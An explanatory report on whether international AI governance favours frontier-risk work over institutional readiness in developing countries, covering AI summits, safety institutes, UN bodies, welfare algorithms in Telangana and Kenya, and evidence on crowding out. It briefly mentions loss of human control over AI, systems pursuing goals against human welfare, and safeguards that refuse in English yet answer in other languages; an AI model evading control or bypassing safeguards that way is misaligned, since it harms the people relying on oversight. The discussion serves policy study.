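# Frontier AI Risk and Institutional Readiness in Developing Countries

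## What are the two agendas, and what does the charge of neglect claim?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that governments and companies use to try to steer artificial intelligence. The frontier-risk agenda is the part that deals with severe harms the most capable AI models could cause anywhere in the world. The readiness agenda is the part that deals with a country's ability to use and oversee AI, keep some of the income AI creates, and protect its workers. Critics charge that international governance is built around frontier risk and neglects readiness, which developing countries need sooner. This charge dates back to at least 2023, and critics often treat several different claims as one when they make it.

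### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They write text and code, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision, whereas older systems did one job each. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, make them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt. A ministry can use one without a foreign subscription, but nobody can recall a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

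Frontier risk is severe harm that the most capable models could cause or enable, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Before releasing a model, a company tests, for example, whether it would help people without training to develop a biological weapon. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies could not rule this out for models they released in 2025, so they added safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, which set out how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. A common device in this field is the "if-then" commitment, in which a company commits to applying a stated protection if a test shows that a model has reached a stated danger threshold.

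Testing and safety frameworks make up much of the frontier-risk agenda. The rest consists of AI safety institutes and proposals to pace development. The institutes, which began with the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, are public bodies that test advanced models and advise governments. The case for pursuing this agenda internationally is that a model can harm a country that had no part in building it.

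### Institutional readiness

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions using staff, money, data, courts and regulators. Institutional readiness is the part of state capacity needed to buy, run, check, correct and stop AI systems.

In the Indian state of Telangana, for example, police first used a system called Samagra Vedika to identify criminals, and the state government now uses it to decide who qualifies for welfare and to catch fraud. Its software compares pairs of records across large databases to predict whether they belong to the same person, a task called entity resolution. A false match can make a poor applicant look rich. The Pulitzer Center reported on a woman named Bee, whose late husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The system wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Officials could override a prediction if they supplied reasons and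 evidence, but they accepted the one in her case.

Amnesty International (2024) identified the supplier as a private firm, Posidex Technologies. It spent a year designing and attempting an outside audit of the software but could not complete it (*New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights*, 2024).

A government can fall short at any of the five steps in the definition. To buy a system well, it has to write a right of inspection into the contract. To check the system, somebody has to sample its matches, trace the people matched and count the errors, preferably before anyone wrongly loses a ration card. To correct errors, the government needs an appeal process that reaches an official with the authority and time to look at the case. Stopping the system is harder, because a regulator, court or minister has to be willing to switch off something the state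 has already paid for.

Kenya's new health insurance shows why checking an AI system is not enough. The country's Social Health Authority asks people about their living conditions and possessions, uses machine learning to predict their income from the answers, and charges them a percentage of the prediction, as Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) explains. According to Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, consultants warned that the algorithm was essentially unfixable, and the government launched it anyway. In People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026), the authority says the system is fairer than the old one and protects low-income households. If the investigators are right, Kenya was warned about the algorithm, but nobody was obliged to act on the warning.

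### Income, work and the label "developing"

Value capture is the share of the income created by AI that stays in a country as wages, profits and taxes. When a bank in Accra pays a monthly fee to a model company in California, the fee leaves Ghana. Ghana keeps the pay of the local staff who fit the model into the bank's systems, any extra profit the bank makes, and whatever tax the government can collect. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models, also earns money, but poor countries have little compute. Africa has 18 percent of the world's people and less than 1 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to *From Divide to Delivery*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

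Worker impacts include the jobs that AI removes and those that are never created because of it. India and the Philippines grew partly by selling call-centre and back-office work to rich countries. In *Six takes on AI and global development*, Tadepalli (2026), a development economist who moved into AI safety, thinks countries can no longer grow this way, though he says his views on the subject are worth very little. Much of the damage would come from abroad, and the Philippine labour ministry has no authority over a London company that stops buying services from Manila.

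"Developing countries" usually means low- and middle-income countries. *The AI governance gaps in developing countries*, an early statement of the charge from 2023, treats the label as contested and gives the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country that year as 13,205 dollars of national income per person. The countries under this label have little in common on AI. India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, and *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the budget of its national AI mission at roughly 1.25 billion dollars. Kenya has far less to spend but belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people. The World Bank classes it as high-income, while the United Nations counts it among the small island developing states. Barbados is constrained by its size, and even a well-run government that small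 would struggle to staff both a model-testing body and an inspectorate for public algorithms. The complaint that developing countries lack seats at AI summits applies more to Barbados than to India.

### Three versions of the charge

Liz Orembo (2026) makes one version of the charge in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, an essay Tech Policy Press published on 28 July, three weeks after the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise between a system, the institution using it and the society around it. A model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in a welfare office that hears no appeals. She also argues that instruments such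 as transparency reports depend on working courts, data-protection authorities and a free press to turn disclosure into consequences.

Orembo calls the frontier concerns legitimate. She objects, first, that international work measures one kind of risk and overlooks another and, second, that few countries of the Global South help decide what counts as a safety problem. Other critics add a causal claim.

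**Omission.** On this version of the charge, the governance agenda leaves out readiness. Galdon Clavell and Magaard direct the charge at the safety institutes, which they say examine frontier models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use. They grant that rich countries' institutes share this limit. Rich countries, however, have other layers of scrutiny that most poorer countries lack. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a related complaint about research, reporting that the AI safety literature contains no attempts to address racial harm. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) extends the argument to security policy, which it says overlooks surveillance and automated over-policing in the Global South.

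The omission claim would gain support if the mandates, declarations and budgets of the main governance bodies contained nothing on public institutions, income or work, or mentioned them only without funding. Programmes on these subjects with staff and funds would refute it. The bodies have to be assessed together because one may leave a subject to another. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did so partly to complement the UN's scientific panel on AI. The safety report therefore has a gap when read alone, but this may be a sensible division of labour if the panel has the means to do its share.

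The claim of **exclusion** is that developing countries lack a seat where others make the rules. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues broadly that most of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI. An older version of the claim concerned clubs of mostly rich countries, such as the G7 and the OECD. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which predates Bletchley, also explains why rich countries might talk among themselves. Small, similar groups agree faster, and if only a few countries produce the most advanced systems, perhaps only those few need to coordinate.

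Membership lists and drafting records are the obvious evidence for judging the charge of neglect. The charge gains support if developing countries are absent from the bodies that write standards, or join only after the text is settled. It fails if they hold seats and the records show that they changed the outcome. Attendance alone proves little, since a delegation without technical staff can attend a whole negotiation without influencing it. A government with a seat may also use it to ask for chips and investment instead of raising readiness.

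The causal version of the charge, **crowding out**, holds that attention or money given to frontier risk reduces what readiness receives. AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group, comes close to this claim when it objects to the "outsized attention" superintelligence gets while existing models already need urgent governance, though it also says it takes long-term risks seriously. *Whose Safety?* describes AI safety as having come to dominate AI politics. Neither observation establishes that attention to frontier risk caused readiness to receive less. That would require evidence that a grant, a post or a day of summit time moved from readiness work to frontier work, or that readiness work slowed where frontier attention rose and kept its pace in comparable places where that attention did not rise.

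If both kinds of work grew together, that would be evidence against crowding out, but not conclusive evidence, since readiness work might have grown faster without the frontier agenda. Stronger evidence would be a shortfall in readiness work that began before the frontier agenda, or a better explanation for the shortfall. Chatham House offers an explanation in which rivalry between the United States and China stalled global governance talks, while the European Union shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness. On that account, both agendas suffered from the same pressures, and cutting frontier work would free no resources for a ministry in Lusaka.

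The versions of the charge call for different remedies. Omission calls for new mandates, and exclusion calls for seats and the staff to fill them. Only crowding out gives a reason to shrink the frontier-risk agenda, so it needs the strongest evidence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's forceful criticism does not depend on crowding out. They blame the lack of audits on funding, in that nobody with leverage requires audits or pays for them, and money can be missing even if none was diverted to frontier research.

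### Who presses the charge, and who resists it

Audit practitioners make the charge of neglect most directly. An independent audit is a structured examination of a single AI system, with documented findings, by people who neither built nor run it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard apply a similarly strict standard. Even when they include looser assessments, they count fewer than twenty published examinations of deployed systems across the Global South in a decade. They have a professional interest in more auditing, since Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, but they also know the systems first-hand.

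Development economists tend to argue for readiness without accusing anyone of neglecting it. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) points out that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policy. He recommends better governance and conditions in which businesses can put AI to use. In his account, these priorities compete with industrial policy for public money.

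Governments mostly object to being excluded. Orembo reports that in Geneva a delegate from Pakistan said a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrated infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about risk. In September 2026 the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the UN Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had no adequate part in making, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News.

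Some safety researchers, several of them African, disagree. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that future systems will do the most damage where institutions are weak, armed conflict recurs and exports depend on cheap labour. They argue that general concern about AI is not enough, and that these countries should try to influence how companies develop the most capable models. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* similarly predicts that small groups will first use frontier systems to seize political power in countries that use such systems but do not produce them. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, treat safety as necessary for lasting development, and cite the 2022 ransomware attack that struck more than 20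 Costa Rican government agencies.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, direct the complaint at African governments themselves. They distinguish proximate safety, which concerns present harms such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from structural safety, which concerns concentrated power, weakened oversight and systems that pursue goals in conflict with human welfare. They find that African governments talk mainly about development and say very little about structural safety, and they regard the trade-off between innovation and safety as largely artificial.

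Many people support both agendas. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, by someone who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, makes the exclusion charge on safety grounds, arguing that human oversight of AI can erode unnoticed where regulators are weak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists warning of frontier risk, joined Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, in signing The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, which asks for a broader idea of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety in the Global South to "institutional readiness", and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes using readiness assessments to decide which capacities to build first. On one panel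 in New Delhi, summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo asked for agencies that can enforce standards, the World Bank's Sangbu Kim for early help with capacity, and the investor Jaan Tallinn for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence.

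## Has international AI governance passed over developing countries?

Documents can largely settle the omission and exclusion claims, because governments published the agreements and signatories from each AI summit, and the United Nations published a delegation count from its first dialogue on AI. The exclusion claim was fair for most of the leading forums until 2024 but has become less accurate since. The omission claim is wrong if it means that nobody mentions institutions in poorer countries, because signatories at all four summits did. It is much stronger on money, which rarely accompanied the promises, and on value capture, which the declarations barely mention.

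### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its purpose was to consider the risks of AI and how countries could reduce them together, according to *Secretary-General*, a notice from the UN information centre UNRIC. About 100 people took part, according to Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Ten of the 28 were low- or middle-income countries at the time: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Turkey and Ukraine. Some developing countries therefore took part from the start, but Britain chose whom to invite, and only three of Africa's 54 countries signed.

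The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the danger. The report that Bengio leads came out of this summit. The signatories also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, but gave this one sentence and attached no programme or funding. The declaration mentioned employment only in a list of areas where AI was already in use, and it did not address how countries would divide the income from AI.

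South Korea and Britain ran the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, as two meetings with different participants. The leaders of ten high-income countries and the EU signed the main declaration. They added innovation and inclusivity to safety as aims, and agreed that their safety institutes would work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second text. Nine of those countries were low- or middle-income, and China did not sign. The ministers promised to cooperate with developing countries on research and training and said that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, but no signatory to either text took on an obligation concerning jobs or pay.

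The firmest commitments at the Seoul summit came from sixteen AI companies, which promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit. No commitment on institutional readiness named responsible parties or set a deadline. Of the four summits, Seoul best supports the critics' charges of omission and exclusion.

France, with India as co-chair, broadened the agenda of the Paris summit in February 2025. The programme covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the more than 1,000 attendees that AI's power rested "in the hands of a few", according to Global Issues' *At AI Summit, diplomats and Pharrell mull destiny of tech revolution* (2025). About 60 countries and organisations signed the final statement, including China, India and the African Union, but the United States and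 Britain refused. The signatories pledged to reduce digital divides, avoid market concentration and encourage uses of AI that improve work. The pledge on market concentration is the closest any of these summits came to addressing value capture, because sellers with few competitors can keep more of the income.

At the Paris AI summit, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a non-profit with an initial 400 million dollars to build AI in the public interest. *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a United Nations transcript of closing sessions in Geneva in July 2026, records Current AI's chief executive describing a survey of more than 24,000 open tools and components. The organisation was about to release a chatbot assembled from them, with a Swiss model, Finnish computing power and Indian data. A ministry could adopt such a system without depending on one foreign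 company, but it would still have to hire people to check it.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country, and opened it to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by people who attended, reports 300,000 visitors, while Alanoca and Okolo report 600,000 recorded participants. The event had become closer to a trade fair than a negotiation. Its stated aim was to spread AI's benefits widely. One of the seven working groups dealt with skills, and another with access to resources such as computing power and data.

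The United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in endorsing the New Delhi declaration, as did China, the EU and the other G7 countries. But the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration describes its frameworks as voluntary and non-binding.

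### From safety to diffusion

Brookings describes a shift in focus over these four meetings, from safety in Britain and South Korea, to "action" in Paris, to development and diffusion (the spread of AI into ordinary use across an economy) in New Delhi. According to Brookings, the focus changed because much of the world wanted AI and feared that cost, regulation or unsuitable products would keep it out. American politics pushed in the same direction. Vice-President J.D. Vance spoke in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety", and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

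One criticism of the New Delhi summit is that governments dropped safety. Alanoca and Okolo see a clear move from governance and safety towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies, with safety and ethics researchers meeting at events outside the main programme. Brookings partly disagrees. Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report* there, several sessions dealt with testing, and signatories accepted that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is a foundation for public trust. This was much less than was agreed in Seoul, where companies committed to a specific action by a set date. Safety seems to have remained a topic at the summit but was no longer its purpose.

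The other criticism is that the development promises are voluntary and vague. Each government decides for itself whether it has done enough, and a phrase such as "wide-scale adoption" commits nobody to a number of trained officials or a sum of money. Alanoca and Okolo add that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the chief executives of large technology companies attended. They also draw on Amber Sinha's analysis of the agenda to argue that the summit, although hosted by a developing country and devoted to "democratising" AI, left little room for accountability or for redistributing power and value. Accountability and redistribution are two of the three subjects on the readiness agenda.

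AI can also spread faster than institutional readiness grows. In New Delhi the US government promoted a programme to help partner countries build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models. The Export-Import Bank and other US agencies would help finance the sales, and a new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps would help install the systems. This is real money for AI in developing countries, but it pays for purchase and use, which are only the first two steps of institutional readiness. The Brookings account mentions nothing in the programme for appeals or for staff who could switch a system off, so a government could take up the whole offer and still be unable to find a false match in its welfare database.

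The complaint that summits are "built around" frontier risk fits 2023 and 2024 well, but it was out of date by 2026. By then, developing countries had gained a larger role in the summits, just as the promises made at them became less specific.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The agreement in Seoul led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety" and more accurately describes the members' work, which is to compare methods for testing advanced models, run joint tests and try to agree on how to interpret the results.

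The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only low- or middle-income country among them. Some counts include Singapore as a second developing country. It belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, but the World Bank classes it as high-income, and its income per person is above Britain's. India announced its own institute in January 2025 but was not a founding member.

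Most AI safety institutes have small budgets. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and the US Congress provided up to 10 million dollars in 2024 to set up the American one. Britain is the exception, having started with 100 million pounds. So about ten million dollars a year is enough to take part in the work. A middle-income country could fund that if it chose to, though it would be a large sum for a data-protection authority that does not yet have inspectors.

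The network's founding statement lists inclusion alongside research, testing and guidance. Members promised to share information and technical tools, where possible, with countries at all levels of development. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise that tested the safeguards of language models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. This was useful to Kenya and India, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Telugu is the main language of Telangana, but testing a chatbot in Telugu would not have caught the false match in Bee's case. On this point Galdon Clavell and Magaard's complaint about mandates holds. The institutes could reply that they never promised to inspect welfare systems, and that ten million dollars would pay for little of that work.

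### The scientific panel and the Geneva Dialogue

Every country has a seat at the United Nations, so a claim that developing countries are excluded there has to rest on something other than membership. The General Assembly created two bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments discuss that evidence with companies, researchers and civil society.

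The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions, were selected after a search across 140 countries, and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven domains of the panel's first report, which include economic implications, human rights, and the management and governance of AI. The panel found that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as from unequal access. It included talent, governance and public-service capacity in that gap.

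The panel's remit is wide enough for its report and Bengio's other report to cover different ground. Its powers are limited by design, and the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The report says that weak public services widen the divide, but it doesn't advise finance ministers on what to fund first. The panel also publishes shorter briefs between annual reports. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that a brief on capacity-building, released in November 2026, stresses the value of countries testing AI in their own languages.

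The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Accounts of its size differ. Tanner and colleagues say all 193 UN members took part, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries. The United Nations counts delegations from 163 countries. More than 4,200 people registered, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. Even the lowest country count is well above the number that signed in New Delhi.

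After the meeting the co-chairs described four areas of emerging convergence, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs sustained investment.
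- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to connect existing efforts.

Two of the four areas concern capacity, which governments had ranked first in their written submissions. This is some evidence that having a seat can affect the outcome. None of the areas mentions jobs or income, although delegates had raised both. Romania's representative, for example, called for retraining and for pathways into the new jobs that AI creates. The first area refers to economic implications in general and the second to who benefits, but neither mentions wages, taxes or profits.

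The value of a seat at the Dialogue depends on what the Dialogue can do. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that it cannot bind the United States or China and will do most good by helping other countries adopt compatible standards and safety baselines. The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva. Three weeks earlier, at the G7 summit in Évian, the leaders of the richest democracies had held a working lunch with the heads of AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. France invited India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt to the wider G7 discussions as partners, so a few large developing countries had access to both meetings, while the other hundred or so had access only to the one in Geneva.

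Tanner and colleagues also report on a private discussion among AI policy specialists later in July. More than one participant saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape global AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. They also noticed an imbalance in the mandates, since the panel has three years but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

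### What does the figure of 111 countries count?

Guterres said at the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026 that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to a UN news report carried by allAfrica. The report does not list the countries or explain how they were counted.

Taken literally, the figure of 111 newcomers cannot be right, because the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 and every member state has a vote there. The figure also implies that only 52 of the 163 delegations in Geneva came from countries that had joined an earlier discussion, yet at least 91 countries and organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months before. About 30 UN members did not attend the Geneva meeting. Even if all of them had endorsed the declaration, about 60 endorsers would remain, and at least nine of those would have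 to be organisations for the figure to hold.

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres, checked which countries were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. These included the OECD and G20 principles, a G7 ministerial statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial text. The seven G7 countries were the only ones party to all of the initiatives, and 118 countries were party to none.

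| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

This count is the best single piece of evidence for exclusion, but it has limits. It measures endorsement, so a country that attended a meeting but did not sign counts as absent. It includes a G7 statement that only G7 members could have joined. It also leaves out regional initiatives and ends before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

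Later accounts omit these conditions. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* states that 118 countries "were not part of any major AI governance initiatives", without mentioning the sample of seven. The figure of 111 may be a looser version of the same count, restricted to countries that came to Geneva, or Guterres's staff may have made a separate count. No published source connects the two. The 118 figure is safer to cite, as a description of 2024. The New Delhi endorsements widened participation, but more than 100 UN members still had not signed.

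### Mandates and budgets, body by body

Here, a mandate is written authority to work on a subject, and a budget is money a body can spend on that subject in developing countries. The table shows, for each of the three parts of the readiness agenda, whether a body has a mandate and whether it has a budget.

| Body | Public institutions | Income from AI | Work | Money for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
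| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Voluntary promises | General aims on sharing benefits | Voluntary aims, mainly since Paris | None in the declarations |
| Safety institute network | Testing of advanced models only | No mandate | No mandate | Members pay for their own work |
| UN scientific panel | Can assess, does not recommend | Can assess | Can assess | None to distribute |
| Global Dialogue | Can discuss | Can discuss | Can discuss | None to distribute |
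| UN capacity-building network and proposed fund | Skills and shared expertise | Indirectly, through data and computing power | Skills only | Fund proposed, not yet operating |
| UN agencies | Advice, tools and training | Trade and tax work, little of it specific to AI | Labour standards, through the ILO | Agencies' own budgets |

The resolution that created the Dialogue gives it authority over income and work. UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, published draft themes before Geneva that include the societal, cultural and economic dimensions of AI. Governments therefore had both subjects on the agenda but left them out of the four areas of convergence.

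UN agencies already do more for public institutions than the omission claim suggests. A UNESCO official told the Geneva meeting that 66 UN bodies were running 623 AI capacity-building initiatives, with public institutions as the main beneficiaries. But her figures also show that the effort is thin. Only 87 initiatives involved more than one UN body, and the portfolio held 508 tools and 498 research products, compared with 152 entries for training and reporting of results. A country with too few people who can inspect algorithms gains more from a trained, salaried inspector than from another toolkit. The figures do not show how much funding each initiative has.

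The newest body, the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, links existing centres of expertise instead of setting up another institution. Guterres said in his opening speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*) that more than 20 countries had nominated centres by July. He also called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries a "rounding error" compared with the almost half a trillion dollars that private investors had put into AI infrastructure the year before. In *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on promises already made.

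Guterres proposed a $3 billion global fund in New Delhi to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. He later said in Geneva that he would shortly send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. It was still a proposal in late November 2026, five weeks before he was due to leave office.

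## Does attention to catastrophic risk crowd out other work on AI?

Frontier risk can take a growing share of the attention paid to AI even as attention to other subjects grows. In a hypothetical case, total attention to AI grows from 100 units to 300, and attention to frontier risk grows from 10 to 90. Attention to everything else then falls from 90 percent of the total to 70 percent, but grows from 90 units to 210. People can therefore cite accurate figures for or against the claim of crowding out, depending on whether they use percentages or units.

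Neither figure shows crowding out, because that depends on what would have happened without the frontier agenda. If the other subjects would have reached 240 units without it, frontier risk reduced their total by 30, even though they more than doubled. If they would have reached only 180, because warnings of catastrophe drew people into AI policy who then worked on other parts of it, frontier risk helped them. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the evidence has to come from experiments, budgets and the period when summit hosts gave safety less attention. There is little evidence that frontier risk crowds out public concern about other AI issues, and no clear case of money moving from readiness to frontier work. Competition for scarce specialists is more plausible, but hardly anyone has measured it.

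### Three experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming headlines about AI make people care less about its present problems. They used "existential risk" to mean the possibility that AI escapes human control with catastrophic results, the extreme end of frontier risk. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

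The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and their opening text about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated possible outcomes. In the February study, the researchers asked how capable AI was of causing each one. They later suspected that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in May they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the June study, they asked all three questions.

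Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

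| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

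If reading about existential threats distracted people from immediate harms, it would lower their ratings of those harms, but only one effect is negative. In May, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June study found no such fall, so the May result may well be due to chance. However, the June study had no British participants, so it repeated only part of the May experiment. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

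These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants rated harms on a scale, so they could give ten points to both kinds, while a minister with one vacant post has to choose. The researchers also collected rankings, which do force a choice, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. They measured opinion after a few headlines, whereas a foundation or ministry may hear the same arguments from advisers for years. All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, and people in Kenya or Bangladesh might respond differently. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

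Public opinion may also have little to do with how governments divide their effort. In a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States and four in Europe, respondents ranked AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. Drawing on this survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that elites and institutions mostly decide policy when the public cares so little about a subject. They also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news outlets in several countries also emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks. If frontier risk has crowded out other work, it has probably done so inside institutions.

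### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint found in newspapers and blogs into explicit premises. The argument begins by claiming that talk of existential risk has four effects, and they dispute each one:

- **It increases hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. ChatGPT drew in investors and also made people more worried.
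- **It lets technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation.** Executives did sign the best-known statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and campaigners. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries by playing risks down, so wealth and power seem a likelier cause.
- **It lets companies turn public discussion towards the future.** Companies respond quickly to present harms that damage their brands. Google suspended an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.
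- **It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.** California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

The argument also depends on the premise that, if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, and that rules for today's systems may also reduce future dangers. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up training data first, while someone worried about losing control of AI may think this would achieve little.

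They make a good case against the argument in this form, although one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Nearly all their examples are American. The bills and the presidential order show only that politicians continued to act on present harms, and those politicians might have done more without the attention to catastrophic risk. Most importantly for developing countries, none of the four effects concerns grants, aid or the supply of specialists. Even if none of the four occurred, a donor could still have funded a model-testing laboratory instead of training for judges.

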